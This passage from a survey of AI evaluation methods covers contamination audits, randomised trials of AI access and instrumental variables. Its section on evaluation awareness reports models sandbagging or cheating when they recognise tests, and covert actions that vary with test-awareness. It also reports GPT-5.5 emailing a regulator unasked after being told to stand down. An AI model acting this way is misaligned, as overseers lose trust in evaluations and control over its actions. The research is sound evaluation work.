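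Yang and colleagues then revisited a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They ran 120 tests on 100 clinical cases, combining four kinds of edit, three questions about care, two models and five statistical measures. Only five tests were significant, all from the smaller model when the edit added expressive language such as exclamations and "really". Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more variation than repeating the same prompt did, but 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from the paraphrases, so repeated prompts alone would not have been an adequate baseline.

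The method can still detect a real bias. Yang and colleagues gave two models thousands of short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Rewriting a man's biography as a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This rarely changed the final answer, because the models usually favored one profession strongly. In the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

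That example also shows why the direction of an effect matters. Suppose a paraphrase changes 14 out of 100 treatment recommendations, seven towards treatment and seven away from it, while a gender swap also changes 14, all away from treatment. Both edits change answers at the same rate, but only the gender swap reduces the total number of treatment recommendations. An evaluator who suspects a particular bias should therefore measure the direction of the changes as well as their number.

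A result that doesn't exceed the baseline is weak evidence of no effect, particularly with 100 cases. The paraphrases may not be fully neutral either. Yang and colleagues note that a small change of wording in a clinical text can make the patient seem less reliable or suggest a different diagnosis. If so, the baseline includes the effects of some real changes of meaning, and is too high a threshold for judging the targeted edit.

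### CleanScore: an audit with a control bank

Paraphrase audits, which reword published questions to look for contamination, face the same problem because the rewording may make questions harder or easier. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deal with this by stating how much they are willing to assume about the rewording and carrying that assumption into the final interval.

For each published question, they prepare two fresh forms that keep the answer and the reasoning but change the wording. In a mathematics problem, for example, the names and sentences change while the numbers stay. The gap for one question is the model's mark on the original (1 or 0) minus its average mark on the fresh forms. A model that gets the original and one of the two fresh forms right has a gap of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The average over all questions is the form gap, Δ, and it has two parts:

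Δ = τ + b

where τ is the part due to earlier exposure to the published wording, and b is the gap the same model would have shown without any exposure. The audit measures Δ. Nobody can observe b for a published benchmark, so the data alone don't identify τ.

Opoku and Banahene get a substitute for b from a private control bank. They composed new questions in the style of the benchmark, kept them secret, and rewrote them by the same rules. No model can have seen these questions, so any gap on them, b_C, comes from the rewriting. They then assume that the ordinary gap on the benchmark, b_B, is close to the gap on the control bank:

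|b_B − b_C| ≤ ρ

The rest is arithmetic. Suppose the data place Δ between L_Δ and U_Δ, and b_C between L_C and U_C. Then b_B must lie between L_C − ρ and U_C + ρ. To find the smallest possible τ, subtract the largest possible b_B from the smallest Δ, and do the reverse for the largest:

L_Δ − U_C − ρ ≤ τ ≤ U_Δ − L_C + ρ

For instance, if Δ is between 2 and 8 points, b_C is between −1 and 3, and ρ is 2, then τ is between −3 and 11 points. The form gap Δ is clearly positive, but exposure may have contributed nothing, because the range for τ includes zero. To get 95% confidence in the final interval, Opoku and Banahene use 97.5% intervals for Δ and b_C, since either interval could miss the true value.

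The audit can't estimate ρ, so Opoku and Banahene set it to 2 points for their main results before seeing any data, and also report results for other values. In their simulations with a true mismatch of 5 points and 800 questions in each bank, intervals that assumed ρ = 0 contained the true τ only 44.5% of the time. Intervals with ρ = 2.5 points contained it 93.1% of the time. Those with ρ = 5 points almost always contained it, but were about twice as wide as those with ρ = 0.

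People wrote the benchmark's original questions, but a language model drafted the control questions and all the rewrites. This mismatch gives some reason to worry about the audit, because having a model rewrite a person's text may affect difficulty differently from having it rewrite text that a model wrote.

### What the audit found

Opoku and Banahene audited five open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 200 questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The ten form gaps ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. They had decided in advance to report an advantage only if the intervals for both Δ and τ excluded zero, so they reported none.

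The first run had a fault unrelated to wording. It limited mathematics answers to 320 tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B ran out of room on 30% of them. With a limit of 768 tokens its score rose from 71% to 93%, so the first run had underestimated the model by 22 points. Its form gap barely changed (−0.5 points before, −0.8 after) because the shorter limit had cut off both versions about equally.

The null results are only partly reassuring. For four of the ten pairs of model and benchmark, the interval for Δ allows an advantage of at most about 5 points, and it allows no more than 21 points for any pair. But the full rule, which separates exposure from ordinary rewording effects, rarely detects an advantage. When Opoku and Banahene simulated an advantage of 10 points, the interval for Δ excluded zero in at least 96% of audits, while the full rule reported an advantage in only 5% of the GSM8K audits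 and 11% of the ARC audits.

The detection rate is low mainly because the control banks held only 60 mathematics problems and 40 science questions. With 800 audited questions and 200 controls, the detection rate on GSM8K rises to 58%. One model had a gap of −8.8 points on the 40 science controls, probably by chance. If Opoku and Banahene had ignored the uncertainty in that number, they would have reported that the model benefited from exposure.

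### Planting a leak to test the audit

Opoku and Banahene also checked whether the audit would detect a leak they had planted. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on the published wording of 100 of the audited GSM8K questions. The other 100 served as controls. Fine-tuning can damage a model's arithmetic in general, so they measured the change in accuracy on the leaked questions and subtracted the change on the unleaked ones. They fine-tuned each model four times with different random seeds.

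| Model | Gain on leaked wording (points) | Gain on unseen paraphrases (points) | Difference visible to the audit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, the leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the wording the models had seen and by 19 points on paraphrases they had not. A paraphrase audit detects only the 6-point difference between these gains. It misses the other 19.2/25.2, or about 76%, of the leak's effect on the original wording, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. A share above 100% means that the leak helped more on the paraphrases than on the originals. This happened with StableLM, so an audit of that model would have given the leak's effect the wrong sign.

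These gains are specific to the leaked questions, because any general improvement in mathematics would also have raised accuracy on the unleaked ones and cancelled out of the comparison. They include questions the model would otherwise have forgotten how to answer, as well as newly learned ones. In one of OLMo's training runs, accuracy on the unleaked questions fell by 34 points, which accounts for much of the 46-point gain.

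The audit did even worse on ARC, where the fresh forms changed the question but kept the four answer options. Opoku and Banahene trained StableLM on questions followed by the text of the right option. Accuracy rose by 49 points on the leaked wording and 51 points on the fresh forms, so the visible gap was −2 points. The model could recognise the memorised answer in either version. When Opoku and Banahene also reworded the options, about 20 points of the gain remained.

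The results from the planted leaks seem to conflict with the pretraining experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, where the gains disappeared after rewording. But the models in those experiments were probably too weak to benefit on reworded problems. Most of the models with planted leaks already answered many problems correctly, and could perhaps connect a reworded problem to an answer they had learned.

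We can use the invisible share to calculate how much inflation is still possible after a null result. Suppose an audit shows that the advantage on the published wording is at most 5 points. If 76% of a leak's effect is invisible, the total inflation could still be 5/0.24, or about 21 points. If the share is 50%, the limit is 10 points, and if it is 100%, there is no limit. The calculation assumes that small, deliberately contaminated models resemble the audited one, but the audited model's invisible share could be higher or lower. The audit's null result applies only to the wording, so it does not show that the five models are uncontaminated.

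Researchers have also written entirely new problems in the style of GSM8K, and some model families scored up to 8% lower on them. Part of that drop may come from losing the benefit of practice on the benchmark's typical problem types, which models keep when the questions are only reworded. To show that a model trained on a benchmark, Opoku and Banahene recommend a test by Oren and colleagues that shuffles the order of the questions. A contaminated model may assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. Because the order is usually arbitrary, the test needs no control bank to establish what an uncontaminated model would do, but it doesn't measure how much the leak raised the score.

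### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may not carry over to use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that recognises a capability test may deliberately underperform or use that knowledge to cheat. Deliberate underperformance is especially worrying when testing whether a model has reached a danger threshold, because it looks like a missing capability.

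Experiments provide evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and fewer when the researchers added such reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other work where the effects of awareness differed between models in size and direction, so these results don't provide a standard correction. It also points out that asking a model afterwards whether it was in a test doesn't show whether it had recognised the test while answering.

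Evaluators can try to keep models from recognizing tests by making them more realistic, but whether this works depends on what gives the test away. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish environment-driven awareness, which comes from flaws in the simulation such as tool results that look fake, from task-driven awareness, which comes from the request itself. A model that suddenly has an opportunity to sabotage safety research may reasonably suspect a test, however convincing the simulation is.

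To separate clues in the task from clues in the environment, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute took records of their coworkers' real coding sessions with an AI agent, had a language model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in a simulated environment. Since the tasks matched, any remaining clues had to come from the environment. When models were shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was the test, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognised simulated sessions more easily when they were about sabotage, and often mentioned the high stakes.

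Task-driven awareness doesn't harm an evaluation if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. But many of the riskiest tasks don't yet occur in real use, so evaluators have no real sessions to compare their tests with. Souly and colleagues think some task-driven awareness may be unavoidable for these tasks.

Making the test more realistic can also change what it tests. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked with a tool in which one model simulates the users and tool results that another model encounters. At every step, a copy of the tested model criticised the simulator's next move and helped choose the most realistic version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the simulated session more realistic than a real one in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%.

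The sessions also became longer and more gradual, and their harmful requests less obvious. They followed the intended scenario less closely, particularly when the tested model was GPT-5.5. Worrying behaviour became more common in three of the four models tested and less common in GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the drop in GPT-5.5 to a change in the situations it faced, rather than to it behaving better when it doesn't suspect a test. In the original sessions, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did so when it found evidence of wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had no person to turn to. The more realistic sessions never put it in that position.

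Making a test "more realistic" is therefore another compound treatment. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of awareness has to keep the task fixed while changing the environment. Ahlqvist and colleagues did something similar for realism by starting simulations with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions. Even with the better of their two methods, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the simulated session more realistic in fewer than 20% of comparisons, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. This doesn't contradict the result from Souly and colleagues, who tested older models with different methods.

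Evaluation awareness also complicates paraphrase audits. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists memory of well-known benchmarks, including GSM8K, among the ways a model can recognise a test. Rewording a famous question might stop a model from recognising the test as well as from recalling the memorised answer, and the form gap would combine both effects.

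### Tossing a coin during an agent's run

An evaluator can change individual steps of an agent's run while it is under way. Sawarni and colleagues did this with the customer-support agents of τ-bench Retail. Whenever the agent proposed a tool call, such as looking up an account or cancelling an order, the software tossed a coin to decide whether a stronger model would review it. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Calls that weren't reviewed went ahead as proposed. The outcome was whether the agent completed the customer's whole task.

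Because each coin toss is independent of everything before it, reviewed and unreviewed calls are comparable at every point in the run. Each run contains several small experiments. These share one outcome, so Sawarni and colleagues treat each run as one unit when calculating uncertainty. They collected 2,280 runs for each of two agents.

The effect of reviewing one of an agent's calls depends on whether later calls are also reviewed. For example, an agent might make two calls, first to look up an order and then to cancel it. If it looks up the wrong order in 30% of tasks, and a review of either call always catches the mistake, then reviewing only the first call raises the success rate from 70% to 100%, an effect of 30 percentage points. If a coin toss decides whether the second call is reviewed, the success rate without the first review is already 85%, so the effect is only 15 points. If the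 second call is always reviewed, the success rate is 100% even without the first review, so the first review has no effect.

An evaluator can estimate the second of these effects, where later reviews remain random, directly from the coin tosses by comparing the runs in which a given kind of call was reviewed with those in which it wasn't. To estimate the effect of one review with no others after it, the evaluator would ideally use runs where every later toss came up tails. But with ten calls still to come, that happens in only one run out of 1,024. Sawarni and colleagues instead fit a model of how the effect of a review varies with the situation, and use it to subtract the estimated effects of later reviews. The randomisation doesn't guarantee that this model is right.

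They tested the model by using it to predict the gain from nine policies, each of which always reviews one kind of call and no others, and then running all nine. For every policy, the predicted and measured gains were both positive and their 95% intervals overlapped. This is good support for the model in this setting, though the intervals were wide enough to allow moderate errors.

An average can also be a poor guide to where reviews are useful. For an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only read information had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing requests for account details helped. For an agent based on the weaker GPT-5 nano, reviews helped with both reading information and making changes. Among the changes, the evidence of a benefit was clear for cancelling orders and exchanging items, but not for changing a payment.

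A review is a compound treatment too. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, was a more capable model than GPT-5 nano and spent more effort on reasoning. It could also replace a call with its own. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a better model doing some of the work, rather than from checking. Using the agent's own model as the reviewer might provide a neutral baseline. Because the reviewer here was a model, a company that plans to have people review its agent's actions would have to randomise those human reviews to measure their effect.

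## What do randomised trials of access to AI show?

In a trial of access, researchers randomly assign people or tasks, rather than models or prompts, to two groups. They allow AI in one group and the usual tools in the other, then compare the results. The difference estimates the average effect of having access to AI, including for people who ignore it, use it badly or trust it too much.

A trial that compares one AI model with no AI can't show whether a better model would help more. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 45 minutes with the strongest of three models. With the two weaker models it might take 47 and 46 minutes, or it might take 59 and 54. A trial of the strongest model alone would find a 15-minute saving either way. In the first case, nearly all of that saving comes from having any model. In the second, nearly all of it comes from using a more capable model, so the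 next model may well save more.

To tell the two cases apart, researchers can randomly assign people to models of different capability. Each model then has an effect on the test score and an effect on the outcome, like each product change in Schultzberg's analysis. A single trial with 13 models provides 13 points for checking whether the two effects are correlated.

### Assigning people to stronger and weaker models

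*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 short tasks from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator worked with one of 13 language models or with none. Access to a model cut the average time per task from 601 to 414 seconds. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with 12.3% less time per task and a grade 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale. Translators who had been slow on a first task without AI gained about four times as much speed from extra compute as those who had been fast.

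A year later, Merali repeated the design with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers in a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). Their tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising a report and analysing an A/B test. Experienced people from the same profession graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more. Merali also had models do some of the tasks alone.

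| Change with ten times more training compute | Translators (2024) | Consultants, analysts and managers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by people with a model | −12.3% | −6.3% (about −16% to +6%) |
| Grade of people with a model | +0.25 points | −0.03 points (−0.33 to +0.27) |
| Grade of the model alone | not measured | +0.51 points (0.20 to 0.82) |

The 95% intervals are calculated from Merali's standard errors. The 2025 grades cover only the analytical and writing tasks, which needed no outside tools. The 6.3% time saving is a weak result (p ≈ 0.31), since the data are also consistent with no saving.

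The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they are calculated as if every submission were separate evidence about compute, when that evidence comes from only 13 models. And although people were randomly assigned to models, the amount of compute that went into each model wasn't random, so better data or more careful tuning may explain part of the slope.

Merali's most quoted result is that each year of model progress cut task time by 8% (p ≈ 0.04). The regression includes the people without AI and records them as if they had used a model released in November 2022, the earliest date on the scale. It would therefore show task time falling with later release dates even if every model saved the same amount of time, because everyone without AI has the earliest date. This means the 8% mixes the benefit of having AI with the benefit of having newer AI. Merali also attributes 56% of the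 yearly gain to compute and the remaining 44% to better algorithms, by subtracting the compute effect from the total. The compute effect is so uncertain that compute's share could be anything from below zero to above 100%.

Merali reports that access to any model raised earnings per minute, before bonuses, by 81%. That figure divides a gain of $0.56 by $0.69, the constant in a regression that adjusts for profession and task. The control group averaged $0.98, which makes the gain 57%. Average time fell by only 143 seconds, or about 9%, and this wasn't statistically significant. The changes in earnings per minute and time can differ this much because a few people who finish very quickly have a large influence on average earnings per minute.

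### Better models, but no better work

The result on quality is more solid. On the analytical and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5 points and people with a model averaged 4.3. Models working alone scored higher with more compute, and the best exceeded 6, but people using those models still scored about 4.3. For each tenfold increase in compute, the models' own scores rose by 0.54 points more than the scores of people using them, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.98. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference, even if the interval should be somewhat wider.

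Merali concludes that people improve the output of weak models and lower the quality of strong models' output towards their own level. Participants had little reason to make good output worse on purpose, because handing in a strong model's answer unchanged would probably have earned the bonus. Some may have edited good answers badly. Others may never have received a good answer because they described the task to the model incompletely. The averages don't show how much each explanation contributed. This matters to employers because training people to write better prompts would help only with incomplete descriptions.

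Grading a model alone is a form of benchmarking. Here it didn't predict which models would help people produce better work, even though the benchmark used the same tasks and grading standard as the outcome, making it about as representative as a benchmark can be.

The flat line did not hold for translators, whose grades rose with compute, perhaps because a translator can paste in the whole text and judge the result at once. The participants in 2025 had only a text chat window and limited tools. AI raised total earnings by $0.34 per minute in tasks that required spreadsheets, email or long documents, compared with $1.58 in the other tasks. These results are weak evidence about later agents, which can operate such tools themselves. When an agent does the whole job, the grade of the model alone is also much closer to the outcome that the company cares about. But as long as people rewrite what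 the model produces, the trial is a reason to be cautious about predicting the quality of assisted work from a model's score.

### Experienced developers and their own code

Earlier trials had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, but on tasks written for the experiment, such as building a basic web server. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR that used real work. The 16 developers chose 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They first described each task and predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

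Defining the task before random assignment prevents the common error of mistaking more code changes for more work, since AI can lead developers to split the same work into smaller pieces.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would shorten them by 24%, while economists had forecast a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had shortened the tasks by 20%, even though they had logged the times themselves, so a firm that relied on their opinion would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

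Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI's output was also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and the developers were too optimistic about when to use it. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a code change but left out documentation or tests that the projects required. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count many of these attempts as successes.

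The result comes from only 16 people and doesn't cover small new projects or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues think AI may well save time. It does show that AI in early 2025 could score well on coding benchmarks and still slow experts down.

### The developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (between 38% less and 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more).

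METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

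Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on half of their tasks and 60% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The overall saving is 35%. If the developer submits only the first kind of task, the trial will correctly estimate a 10% saving for the submitted tasks, but that figure is far too low for all the developer's work. Randomisation does not correct this, because the developer selects the tasks before they are randomised.

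*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in METR's data. The estimated speed-up was 6% over the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers' expectations predict speed-ups within the trial, the tasks they kept out of it probably had even larger speed-ups.

Selection after randomisation makes the two groups of tasks incomparable even within the trial. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest ones, the trial would underestimate how useful AI was, because the remaining tasks without AI would be shorter. Task times were also harder to measure, since developers who run an agent often work on something else while they wait, and they struggled to say how long the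 original task took.

METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates are likely a lower bound on the speedup. An increase is well supported, but the data don't provide a good estimate of its size.

### From medical answers to medical decisions

Good medical advice from a language model can only help patients who act on it. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people in Germany a real patient's written description of symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem at home. They were then randomly assigned to see advice on the case from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and answered again.

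Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice and went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT's. Test scores would have suggested some benefit from both. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of earlier studies, found that language models alone made the right choice in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and lay people in 47.3% to 62.4%. Those ranges come from different sets of cases, so they allow only a rough comparison.

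People's average accuracy stayed about the same after ChatGPT's advice because two changes roughly cancelled out. They recognised 91% of emergencies, up from 68%, though there were too few emergencies for this increase to be statistically significant. But they recognised only 8% of the cases that needed no doctor, down from 16%. ChatGPT seems to have made people more cautious. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but a health service might care more about missed emergencies or about crowded waiting rooms.

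Every participant saw a fixed reply instead of holding a conversation, so nobody could get worse advice by leaving out symptoms, as people may have done in the study that Raman and colleagues discuss. The comparison between the two tools is a proper experiment, but the trial had no group that saw no advice, so the change from before to after could partly reflect a second look at the case.

When a test score and a trial disagree, the score may be measuring the wrong thing, even about the model alone. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that many tests force a model to pick a letter after one message, when in practice it would ask a question first. In a small audit of selected cases, less than half of a clinician's judgements fell within the range that the benchmark counted as correct.

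Trials with health workers test more of the steps between a model's answer and a patient's health. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked on written cases with or without a language model. Those with one put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Qualified doctors seem to gain less. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues, on decisions about patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

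*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that measured patient outcomes. About half of the 103 clinical officers, who worked in 16 clinics, had help from a language model in their medical records software. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the model and 2.0% of the other patients. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial rules out a large increase in treatment failure, but a moderate reduction remains possible.

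These results fit a pattern in which AI helps most when the outcome resembles a test question, and less as more human decisions and other causes come between the AI's answer and the outcome. But the trials differed in their models, participants and baselines, so they can't show how much of the pattern is due to those intervening decisions and causes. For example, a medical student presented with a rare disease has more to gain from AI than a clinician treating common infections.

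### Novices in biology

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps novices, so a trial of access is the natural way to assess it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert results.

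A ratio doesn't show how often the novices succeeded. A rise from 5% to 21% and one from 20% to 83% both give a ratio of about four, but they would have very different implications for risk. As in Merali's trial, models alone often did better than people using them. This suggests wasted potential in a product, and also that a danger assessment based on the average novice in a trial may understate what a more skilled user could get from the same model.

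Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a procedure and find hard to put into words. Questions on a screen can only partly test it. The few previous hands-on studies had at most ten participants or ran only briefly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with such work. Its organisers registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group, and used independent assessors, which limits the risk of bias towards a preferred result. The fourfold gain on computer-based tasks can't replace such a trial, because it is a gain in correct answers, and a novice with a correct answer can still fail to carry out the procedure in the laboratory.

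### What can go wrong after the coin toss

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts standards from medicine, economics and psychology into 33 guidelines for trials like these. Many of them address problems that AI creates for ordinary trial designs.

People in the control group may use AI anyway. Suppose AI cuts a task from 60 minutes to 45, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it. The control group then averages 57 minutes, and the trial finds a saving of 12 minutes instead of 15. Screen recordings can reveal forbidden use, and Becker and colleagues found three cases in 54 recordings. An instrumental variable can sometimes correct for partial use. A subtler problem is that people who have come to rely on AI may be slower without it than they were before they had it. The trial then measures the time they lose when AI is taken away,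 which can be more than the time they saved by gaining it.

If the developer updates the model partway through a trial, the estimate becomes an average of the effects of two versions, with weights that depend on the recruitment schedule. Researchers can avoid this by using one fixed version, as long as the company keeps it available, but ordinary users may already have moved to a newer one.

Spillovers occur when one person's access affects another's outcome. A Kenyan clinician who learned something from the model could have passed it on to a colleague in the control group at the same clinic, which would shrink the measured difference. Randomising whole clinics would largely prevent this but would leave only 16 clinics to compare. In METR's trials the same developer worked both with and without AI, so a trick learned from the AI on one task could speed up a later task done without it.

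Short, artificial tasks are easy to grade but may not represent real work. METR instead let developers choose their own tasks, which later allowed them to hold some back. For future trials, METR is considering fixed tasks, which would remove this selection but be somewhat less realistic. It may also run shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, or assign each developer to AI or no AI for the whole trial. Assigning developers this way would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to join, and the trial would need more developers for the same precision.

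A trial has low power if it is too small to detect an effect of realistic size. Lowering treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, for example, would be a valuable improvement. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, more than twice as many as in the Kenya trial. The formula assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. If each clinician sees m patients whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients. With 94 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01, that factor is 1.93.

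Small trials can also produce false alarms. The guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's impact, rather than the usual 0.05. METR's 19% slowdown has a p-value of roughly 0.03, judging by its confidence interval, so it would count only as suggestive. The stricter threshold is sensible for announcing an effect but would be dangerous for declaring a model safe, because a small trial can easily miss a real increase in what novices can do.

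### Are the results out of date when they appear?

A trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, and meanwhile AI companies release new models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that better version control doesn't solve this. METR published its finding of a 19% slowdown in July 2025, and by February 2026 its estimates for returning programmers pointed towards a speed-up. The 19% figure describes the effect of tools that most programmers no longer use.

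Researchers can use a trial to estimate how outcomes change with a model's capability, and this relation may last longer than any single model. If people's results improve by a steady amount for each ten points on a benchmark, a firm can predict the effect of next year's model from its score. In Merali's 2025 trial, the quality of assisted work didn't improve with more capable models. A firm that finds the same pattern learns that waiting for a better model won't help unless the firm also changes how people use it.

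Comparing models with each other also makes a trial easier to run, because developers who refuse to work without AI may well accept last year's model for half of their tasks. The trial would then measure what the newer model adds. Firms often want to know this, since few are still deciding whether to use AI at all. If researchers include the same older model in each new trial, they can link the results over time, provided the tasks stay comparable and out of the training data.

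The reply works only if the relation is stable and precisely estimated, and Merali's estimates show how hard that is. For a model with 100 times more compute, the 2025 slope predicts almost no change in the grade of assisted work, but the interval runs from a loss of 0.67 points to a gain of 0.55. Recruiting more participants would narrow the interval only up to a point, because the number of distinct models also limits how precisely a trial can estimate the effect of capability.

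The relation can stop holding when people change how they work. If an employer told its staff to submit the strongest models' answers unedited, grades could rise by nearly two points without any new model, and a slope estimated from a trial in which people edited the answers would not have predicted the rise. A firm that makes such a change needs a new trial, or at least a rollout staggered so that researchers can analyse it as a natural experiment.

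## When can an instrumental variable be trusted?

Some people in a trial of AI ignore their assignment. In the earlier example, a fifth of the control group secretly used AI, so the trial found a saving of 12 minutes instead of 15. Researchers who know how many people used AI in each group can correct this by dividing the measured saving by the difference in usage rates. Usage was 100% in one group and 20% in the other, a difference of 0.8, and 12/0.8 = 15 minutes.

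This correction uses the random assignment as an instrument, which is a variable that influences the treatment, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Here the treatment is using AI, which people partly choose even though a coin toss decides their assignment. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) traces the method to economists of the 1920s, who studied markets where buyers and sellers, not researchers, determined the prices.

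The correction is valid under four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | How a trial of AI use could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Assignment changes how many people use AI | Nearly everyone uses AI in both groups |
| Independence | Assignment is unrelated to anything else that affects the work | Managers move their best people into the AI group |
| Exclusion | Assignment affects the work only by changing who uses AI | People work harder because the firm chose them |
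| Monotonicity | Assignment to AI stops nobody from using it | A security briefing for the AI group scares off people who already used AI |

A coin toss ensures independence but none of the other conditions. Researchers can check relevance by counting the users in each group. *IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that no comparable test exists for independence or exclusion, so researchers have to argue for them from knowledge of the setting.

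### The Wald estimator

Suppose a firm offers an AI licence to a random half of its staff. Eighty percent of those with an offer use AI, and 30% of the others use it through private accounts. The average grade for work is 5 points higher in the group with the offer. Let Z be 1 for people with an offer, X be 1 for people who use AI, and Y be the grade.

*Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993) describes this kind of problem using potential-outcomes notation. Each person has two potential treatments, X(1) with an offer and X(0) without one, which gives four types of people. Always-takers use AI whether or not they get an offer, never-takers don't use it in either case, compliers use it only with an offer, and defiers use it only without one.

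Because the firm made its offers at random, both groups contain the same mix of types, apart from chance. Monotonicity means there are no defiers. The only users in the group without an offer are therefore always-takers, so they make up 30% of the staff. The only non-users in the group with an offer are never-takers, who make up 20%. The remaining 50% are compliers.

The offer doesn't change whether always-takers and never-takers use AI, so under the exclusion restriction it doesn't change their grades either. The whole gap in grades must therefore come from the compliers:

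E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = (share of compliers) × (average effect on compliers)

The share of compliers is the difference in AI use between the groups. Dividing by it gives the Wald estimator:

effect on compliers = (E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[X | Z=1] − E[X | Z=0])

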